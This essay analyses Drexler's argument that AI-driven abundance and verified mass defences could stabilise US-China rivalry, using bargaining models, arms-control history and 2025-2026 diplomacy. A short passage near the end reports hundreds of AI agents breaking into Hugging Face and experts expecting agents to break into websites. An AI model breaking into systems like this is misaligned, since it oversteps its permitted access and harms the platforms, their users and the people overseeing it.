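A state that arms only to protect itself can still frighten its neighbour into arming. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that this security dilemma is most severe when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell attacking weapons from defending ones, because even peaceful states then have reason to fear each other. If defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone, and a state that builds attacking weapons reveals its intentions.

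Fearon objects that this explains arms races better than it explains wars, since two frightened states could still make a deal. But he shows that if striking first gives an advantage, there may be no deal that both would keep. Suppose war does each side damage worth a fifth of what is at stake, and whichever side attacks first wins with probability w. Each side will then keep a deal only if the deal gives it a share above w − 0.2.

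| Attacker's chance of winning | Shares for A at which neither side attacks |
|---|---|
| 80% | none |
| 60% | 40% to 60% |
| 50% | 30% to 70% |
| 30% | 10% to 90% |
| 20% | any |

Even an equal division can't keep the peace when attackers usually win, but a division of 99 to 1 is stable when they win only a fifth of the time. The second result is the strongest support in Fearon's work for Drexler's claim that great inequality doesn't have to make anyone insecure.

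Fearon doubts that striking first has often been so attractive that no stable deal existed. Even in July 1914, when European leaders greatly exaggerated the advantages of striking first, he finds none who thought attacking was best regardless of what diplomacy achieved. He thinks an advantage for attackers more often narrows the range of stable deals, which makes bluffs and misjudgements more dangerous.

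### Defending against a richer rival

In Fearon's model, the chance that an attack succeeds doesn't depend on wealth, but in practice a richer attacker can buy more weapons. If A has 90 per cent of the wealth, B has 10 per cent, and both spend the same fraction on arms, B is safe only if each unit of its spending can stop nine units of A's. At 99 to 1, each unit must stop ninety-nine. In AI Prospects, Drexler claims that defensive stability is possible despite unequal resources, which would be hard to believe if it required defensive weapons that good.

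Drexler avoids this requirement in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024). In a footnote, he calls the idea of "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that states deploy attacking and defending weapons in roughly similar quantities. Under his plan for verified defences, rivals would instead agree to build far more defences than attacking weapons. Interceptors that usually miss can still protect a country that has a hundred of them for every incoming missile. No state could have built such a force quickly in the past, but Drexler thinks that with AI the change could take years rather than decades, or perhaps only months.

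Powell points out that a state may go to war because deterring its rival forever would cost more than fighting once. Abundance would also weaken this reason for war if strong defences used up only a tiny part of a much larger economy.

In the two-period example, good defences would also remove the shift in power that leads D to attack. Suppose these defences hold any attacker's chance of winning to 0.2, now and later, however rich the attacker becomes. Attacking now is then worth 0.16 + 0.16G to D, while peace is worth up to 1 + 0.16G, so D keeps the peace whatever the value of G.

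An agreement to favour defence also has to prevent a quick return to offence. Suppose that each side's defences can stop ten times the attacking force the agreement allows, and that a violator can double its force every month. Unless the other side notices and builds more defences, the violator will overwhelm them in a little over three months, or a little over three weeks if its force doubles every week. Cheating would probably be easier for the richer side, which has more factories to convert.

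A state that finished its defences first and kept its old missiles could attack without much fear of retaliation, so its rival might see those defences as preparation for a first strike. This fear was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Drexler calls for coordinated deployment, which solves this problem only if neither side can get far ahead.

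Some threats might not come from rival governments. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether human-level AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive capabilities more widely available. In the second case, a treaty between great powers would be only part of the answer, because it wouldn't bind terrorists.

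Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attack or defence overall. Pruet and colleagues say the technical questions that will decide this remain open, and none of the senior security experts they interviewed was confident of predicting AI's effects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, recommend that, whatever course the technology takes, the United States make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. This strategy requires much less trust than Drexler's plan because it doesn't depend on an agreement, but it leaves rivals free to keep building weapons.

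### Verification that keeps some secrets

Verification is difficult because information that proves a state is honouring an agreement may also help an enemy attack that state. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where its radar is weak. In *Security without Dystopia* (2024), Drexler proposes structured transparency, which controls what each side can learn, how often it can ask and who must approve.

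Suppose that two rivals install sensors in each other's arms factories. The data goes to a sealed computer, where an AI system searches it for signs of forbidden weapons. It can report only those signs, and it answers a fixed number of questions a month, so neither side can use it for general spying. Strong evidence of cheating would unlock more detail, but only if officials from both countries entered their keys. (A cheater would refuse, so the rules would have to treat refusal as a violation.)

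Drexler points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted crude versions of such controls. They let inspectors visit missile sites a limited number of times and exposed their silos to each other's satellites. So hostile states can agree to reveal selected secrets, but they may not continue to do so. The 1987 treaty that opened missile factories to inspectors collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

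Structured transparency could help with the bluffing that Fearon describes. *Defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggests that sufficiently secure AI systems would let parties share sensitive information with a trusted intermediary. In 1904, such an intermediary might have told Russia that Japan was stronger than it looked, without revealing Japan's plan of attack. But Russia would have had to trust the intermediary, and might have responded by sending more troops instead of making concessions.

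*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, which Drexler cites, identifies three basic difficulties with sharing information. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Useful information often comes bundled with facts its owner wants to hide, and whoever oversees the system needs overseers too. The paper argues that recent cryptographic methods make these difficulties less fundamental than they often appear. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) also finds workable ways to verify agreements about AI, and argues that investing in them now would make future agreements cheaper and less risky for the states that join.

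Better information doesn't solve every commitment problem, however. In the two-period example, D and R had no secrets from each other, and D attacked because it knew exactly how strong R would become. Verification helps D only if it reveals a violation early enough for D's defences or allies to stop R. In Drexler's plan, structured transparency and mass defence therefore depend on each other.

### Uncertainty about who would win

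Drexler also replies that nobody can know who would win an AI race or a war fought with advanced AI. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), he expects this uncertainty to last because experts disagree even about present systems, new methods keep upsetting forecasts, and automated research will make sudden leaps more likely. He adds that governments can't be sure what their rivals have discovered or stolen, citing Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went undetected in American infrastructure for years.

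If neither side knows which of them will grow stronger, neither has a clear reason to attack before it declines. Suppose D would win a war now with probability 0.5 and thinks this is equally likely to rise to 0.7 or fall to 0.3. Attacking is worth 0.4 + 0.4G and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.4G, so D keeps the peace at any G. But if D's chance of winning now is 0.7, and its later chance is still equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3, it attacks once G exceeds about 2.8. Uncertainty about the future therefore restrains equal rivals much more than it restrains a leader who expects to lose its lead.

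Fearon's work suggests a further objection, that uncertainty can cause war when each side has private reasons for confidence, even though it discourages war when both are equally unsure. In the example of the $100, an acceptable division exists as long as the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to less than 140 per cent. If each puts its chance at 80 per cent, the total is 160 per cent and no division is acceptable to both. In the case of Volt Typhoon, one side knew something the other didn't, which is the kind of uncertainty that Fearon thinks leads to war. Even if Drexler is right that nobody can justify such confidence, governments can still act on it.

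Drexler recognises that differences in perception could lead to dangerous miscalculation. He also admits that escaping from uncertainty could be dangerous, because a state that believed it was losing the race might see an existential threat and take extreme measures. One he mentions is a nuclear explosion high above the sea near a rival's coast, which could wreck data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. Structured transparency could therefore be risky, since inspections that revealed who was ahead might remove the uncertainty that was keeping the peace. Drexler wants verification to leave stabilising uncertainties in place, but it may become clear only afterwards which ones were stabilising.

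Uncertainty about who will win matters less if the race could ruin both sides. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games, then adds a growing danger of misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems. He finds that these shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Like a war that would forfeit the growth, they give the leader something to lose by going on.

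Some strategists think the threat of attack could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose "mutually assured AI malfunction". As Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) explain in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the premises behind this idea, beginning with the claim that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a peace based on threats of preventive attack and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, an approach closer to Drexler's.

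Leaders' beliefs largely determine how tempting a preventive attack looks. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether the prospect of human-level AI could tempt states into war, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* similarly argues that states would have reason to strike first if they thought an AI system that could take over the world was imminent, even if nobody could build one.

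Drexler wants leaders to take the prospect of vast AI capabilities seriously. But a government that accepts his forecast of what AI can do without accepting his case for defence will expect a rival to become overwhelmingly strong and see no way to be safe from it. That government would have more reason to attack than one that had never heard his argument.

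## How an unfamiliar option could reach decision-makers

How officials come across Drexler's argument matters because accepting only half of it could make a government more dangerous. The obstacle he described in his 2018 talk was that the technologies he considers realistic were not credible to officials. A diplomat who proposed a treaty on the assumption that output would soon grow a thousandfold would probably have lost her influence, even if the assumption was right.

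### Starting from milder technologies

Drexler suggested that analysts argue from technologies that are milder than the ones he expects but similar in kind. He gave several pairs:

| What Drexler thinks realistic | What officials might discuss |
|---|---|
| AI services at a superintelligent level | Wide use of high-end AI |
| Production limited only by physics | Strong automation that firms can scale up |
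| Energy on the scale of the Sun's output | Very cheap solar power, with enough to spare for carbon capture |
| Resources from across the solar system | Asteroid mining and more efficient use of materials |
| Complete defensive stability | A move towards stronger defences |

The milder technology should bring the same kinds of opportunities and risks, so it should call for the same kinds of policy. Officials already worry about what automation will do to jobs, so they can discuss how to share its gains without taking a view on nanotechnology. If the expansion turns out to be far larger, any agreement they draft may still be useful.

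This is a sensible way to start a conversation, but the milder version gives a weaker reason to cooperate. In the earlier bet between sharing and grabbing, a tenfold expansion lowers the break-even risk only to about 20 per cent, while a thousandfold expansion lowers it to 8 per cent.

For defences, the milder version may even call for the opposite policy. Complete protection on both sides would remove the fear of attack, but partial protection can revive fears of a first strike like those that helped bring about the 1972 limits on missile defences. Two governments might therefore limit partial defences and still want complete ones. Analysts would have to check each of Drexler's pairs separately.

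Some of his vocabulary has since become official. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September 2026 that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But Trump said he dislikes "artificial" because it makes the technology sound fake, so the new name is little evidence of what either government expects AI to do.

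### Unofficial talks and contingency plans

In unofficial "track two" talks, academics, retired officials and others from rival countries explore ideas that their governments can later adopt or disown. Soviet and Western scientists, for example, discussed nuclear testing and missile defence at the Pugwash conferences years before their governments agreed to limit either. Drexler wants similar groups to draft agreements for a world of AI-driven abundance. He also wants them to learn how soldiers, party officials and billionaires describe their concerns, so that these people can recognise their interests in the proposals.

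The drafts can then go into contingency plans, which governments make for events they don't expect. Drexler imagines officials replying, in effect, that they have to deal with the real world, but may take the advice if something this strange does happen. This would commit them to much less than a change of policy would. He adds in AI Prospects that leaders don't have to endorse or even commission such plans. A few analysts who think the work worthwhile can do it while official policy remains competitive.

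Governments have often lacked such plans when they needed them. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, recall that the September 11 attacks reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended Joe Biden's hope of stable relations with Moscow. Policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly hadn't planned for their hardest versions. Chorev and Predd expect AI to be even more disruptive, and think some ideas that seem infeasible today will seem urgent in hindsight.

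This supports Drexler's case for preparing early, but September 11 also shows that a shock can lead to war. Some American officials had wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for years, and the attacks gave them the chance. Defence ministries also keep plans for sabotage and preventive attack, and a frightened leader may choose one of those.

### The late pivot

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler sketches how a change of course could happen in four stages. Researchers first study how AI could make defences work and draw lessons from American and Soviet arms control. Their studies lead to unofficial talks, and AI systems help turn the ideas into detailed proposals. As contingency plans spread through institutions, they influence how officials interpret new developments, though official policy stays the same.

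In the second stage, the tipping point, uncertainty about AI grows until governments have to reassess their strategies, and the earlier talks provide a framework for official negotiations. Military establishments accept the change partly because they will have new defences to build. In the third stage, urgency overcomes bureaucratic routine. The rivals verify each other's first steps, then quickly shift their forces towards defence, and each success makes further cooperation easier. By the fourth stage, the great powers are still independent and still quarrel, but none of their quarrels threatens their survival.

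Drexler thinks it would be unrealistic to ask governments to reverse their policies today, but he thinks smaller adjustments are possible. A government that no longer regards conflict as inevitable, in his view, should be more reluctant to damage relations with its rival. He also expects AI to make large-scale defences much quicker to build, which is a technical reason to wait.

Drexler explains very little about the tipping point, the part of his account that most needs explaining. He describes governments as already racing despite great uncertainty, so more uncertainty may not make them stop. Prepared plans would give them an alternative, but each government would still have to believe that its rival was ready to change course at about the same time.

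### Pressing a rival towards a shared gain

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler considers a case in which Party A has concluded that strong defences would make both sides safer, while Party B still wants superiority. A presses B to accept an arrangement that would benefit B too. The pressure is meant to overcome B's ignorance, inertia or mistrust, rather than to extract a concession as in ordinary coercion. Drexler expects some of B's analysts to agree with A, so he advises against a visibly confrontational approach. He adds that B should be welcome to press A in the same way.

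He borrows a distinction between threats and warnings from *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise to punish someone even though doing so would also hurt the person making it, so the target may not believe it. A warning is a statement of what the speaker's own interests will lead them to do anyway. Suppose one farmer wants the shared borehole and the other would rather go on suing. If the first farmer says, "If you refuse, I'll dam the stream and flood both our barns," he is making a threat. If he says, "If you refuse, I'll have to keep fighting you in court," he is giving a warning, because he has no better choice.

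Drexler prefers warnings. For example, country A can point out to country B that an uncontrolled arms race endangers them both, which is true whatever A intends. He also thinks that if B rejects mutual security despite understanding that it is feasible, the refusal would suggest possible hostile intent, and A would naturally arm faster.

That inference can easily go wrong. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B is hostile, and is certain that a hostile B would refuse. If a peaceful B would also refuse 60 per cent of the time, because it doubts the technology or distrusts A, then a refusal raises the chance that B is hostile to only about 29 per cent. If a peaceful B would refuse just 10 per cent of the time, a refusal raises that chance to about 71 per cent. A can therefore learn little from a refusal until B has good reason to believe that the defences would work and that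 A would keep its word.

B has a similar problem in judging A. Any coercer can claim that a deal is good for its victim, and Drexler accepts in AI Prospects that a military build-up can provide leverage for this kind of diplomacy. If A arms while urging B to accept inspectors, B can't easily tell whether A wants mutual security or B's surrender. People also distrust proposals from an adversary, as many Americans did when they thought an arms-reduction plan was Gorbachev's.

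Drexler proposes relying on facts that B can check. He wants open technical and strategic analyses, which B's experts could examine with their own AI systems. B could use these to judge the arrangement, but it would probably learn more about A from how A acts. For example, A could admit inspectors first, spend its new money on interceptors instead of missiles, and offer to sign a draft that B had helped write. Those steps would set back a state bent on domination. The Montreal Protocol combined pressure with benefits in roughly this way, through trade restrictions and a fund for poorer countries.

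A later proposal takes coercive cooperation much further, and suggests that a mutually beneficial aim does little to limit the means people will consider. France, Britain and the European Union would press the United States and China to put most advanced computing under an international organisation. The pressure could begin with trade restrictions, proceed to cyberattacks and sabotage, and end, as a last resort, with missile strikes on data centres. The proposal calls these measures a warning, because a state in mortal danger would resort to them anyway, but leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm. By Schelling's distinction, the last step looks like a threat, because a French strike on American data centres could bring ruin on France, and Washington might well not believe that Paris would order one.

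### Drexler's forecasting record

Officials asked to prepare for the world Drexler describes may want to know how his earlier forecasts turned out. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he made the remarkable prediction that a worldwide hypertext system would exist within about a decade. But a later evaluation ranked him last among seven futurists who made forecasts in 1995 for the next thirty years. He had expected that by now there would be machines that build products atom by atom, uploaded human minds, and ways to revive people preserved by freezing.

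Drexler now rarely predicts dates, which is a better defence of him than saying that he will have been wrong only by a factor of two if all this happens in the next thirty years. That second defence won't persuade anyone who doubts that it will happen at all. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, Drexler argues that participants should look for ways to succeed and leave estimating the odds to spectators. When participants work backwards from a good outcome, they should also consider that solving one problem may help solve the others.

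Suppose a good outcome requires steerable superintelligence, secure software and working defences, and each seems to have a one-in-five chance. If the three were independent, the chance of getting all three would be less than 1 per cent. But if steerable superintelligence raised the chance of each of the others to 80 per cent, the chance of getting all three would be about 13 per cent. Someone who ignored these connections would dismiss the good outcome too quickly.

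But participants also need estimates of how likely the technology is and when it might arrive. A ministry with ten analysts, for example, needs these estimates to decide how many of them should prepare for a late pivot. Drexler's record casts the most doubt on his claims that depend on atomically precise manufacturing, and less on his inspection proposals, which don't require a thousandfold expansion.

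### The danger of waiting too long

Drexler wants the pivot to come "late in the game, but before a crisis", but governments may not recognise that moment until it has passed. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI makes strong defences possible, and eighteen months later one power becomes so sure of winning that no monitoring could deter it from cheating. If the rivals need a year to negotiate and another to build the defences, they will finish six months too late. If unofficial groups have already settled most of the terms, negotiation might take only three months, and the rivals would finish with three months to spare.

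Preparation could therefore be decisive, but the plan allows little delay. The Schuman Plan began operating more than two years after it was announced.

*towards mutually assured cooperation* recommends starting cooperation early, with increasingly demanding milestones. It argues that, without adequate assurances, whoever leads an AI race soon looks like a threat to everyone else, and that early cooperation is the easiest remedy. Rivals may also agree to fairer terms before they know who will win. Drexler could accept small early steps to build confidence, but he doubts that governments will do much more until events force them to reconsider.

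### Abundance as an excuse to race

If advanced AI will make everyone rich and also supply the defences, a company or government can claim that the responsible course is to build it as fast as possible. Drexler's late pivot makes this excuse easier to use, because it begins with governments continuing their present policies. A government could cite his argument for years while racing to build AI and never make the pivot.

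Drexler can reply that the race is happening anyway, and that he wants to redirect what it produces. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he expects that the skills and factories rivals develop while competing will be useful for building defences. This is reasonable, but it helps only if others can distinguish a government preparing to switch to defence from one that is only racing.

In Strange Cities, Owen Cotton-Barratt asks which concrete actions would lead towards or away from a Paretotopian world. He also asks how concentrated the economy will become if only a few firms can afford the largest models, which effects of AI will arrive first, and what people should choose to automate first. The order in which these effects arrive could be decisive. If AI can find nuclear submarines before it can provide strong defences, a government might panic before it has a safe alternative.

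Drexler's argument suggests some tests, though his four-stage scenario doesn't answer these questions. Funding research on verification, opening a military site for trial inspections and building weapons that can only defend would be steps towards the world he describes, while secret work on disabling a rival's nuclear deterrent would lead away from it. A new data centre is compatible with either course, so a rival can't infer much from it.

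### What governments and companies said in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, about sixty countries and organisations, including China, signed a declaration in Paris in favour of international AI governance. The United States and Britain declined (Katz 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain wanted more practical clarity and a more serious treatment of national security, while the United States reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. China's signature is weak evidence of a change in its perceived interests, because the declaration mostly listed priorities and committed its signatories to little.

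By June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an agreement on AI arms control. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. But Trump also said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", CBS News reports. He claimed a lead of at least a year and said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology. Xi sounded closer to Drexler. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he described economic competition as a race in which each side tries to catch up with the other, not a contest of winners and losers. A country that is behind has good reason to say this even if its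 view of its interests hasn't changed.

Rivals who still want to win can both benefit from an incident channel. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for decades. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the new channel to cover events like an AI agent breaking into websites or an accidental cyberattack shutting down a hospital. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such incidents may be the nearest thing so far to Drexler's "hard shove", but they draw attention to AI's dangers and do little to make abundance or strong defences more credible. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations could support.

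In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, six governments and ten companies came closer to describing a shared interest. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and companies including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories called AI's opportunities and risks global and said that neither states nor companies could manage the risks alone. They promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and better early-warning systems.

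The United States and China did not sign. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The companies also had a commercial reason to join, since the signatories asked for clear and predictable regulation. Their signatures show they were willing to describe the risks as a common problem, but not that they would give up an advantage to solve it.

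Two days later, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had spoken of combining competition with responsible leadership. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be a small step in the direction Drexler wants, because it would give their technical staff experience of working together that could later help with verification.

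Meanwhile, American officials were using the prospect of prosperity to build a coalition without China. The United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They described economic security as fundamental to national security and called for trusted supply chains. The US State Department said no nation could secure the foundations of the new era alone. These governments expect large gains from AI and accept that they must cooperate to get them, but they have chosen to cooperate within a bloc.

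On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China objected, and that when the presidents met in Shenzhen three days later, Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. The meeting was warm, but The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved. Restricting a rival's access to chips makes sense for a government that regards the rival's progress as its own loss. If it expected both countries to gain more from a secure share of a much larger total, it might offer access in return for inspecting how the rival used the chips.
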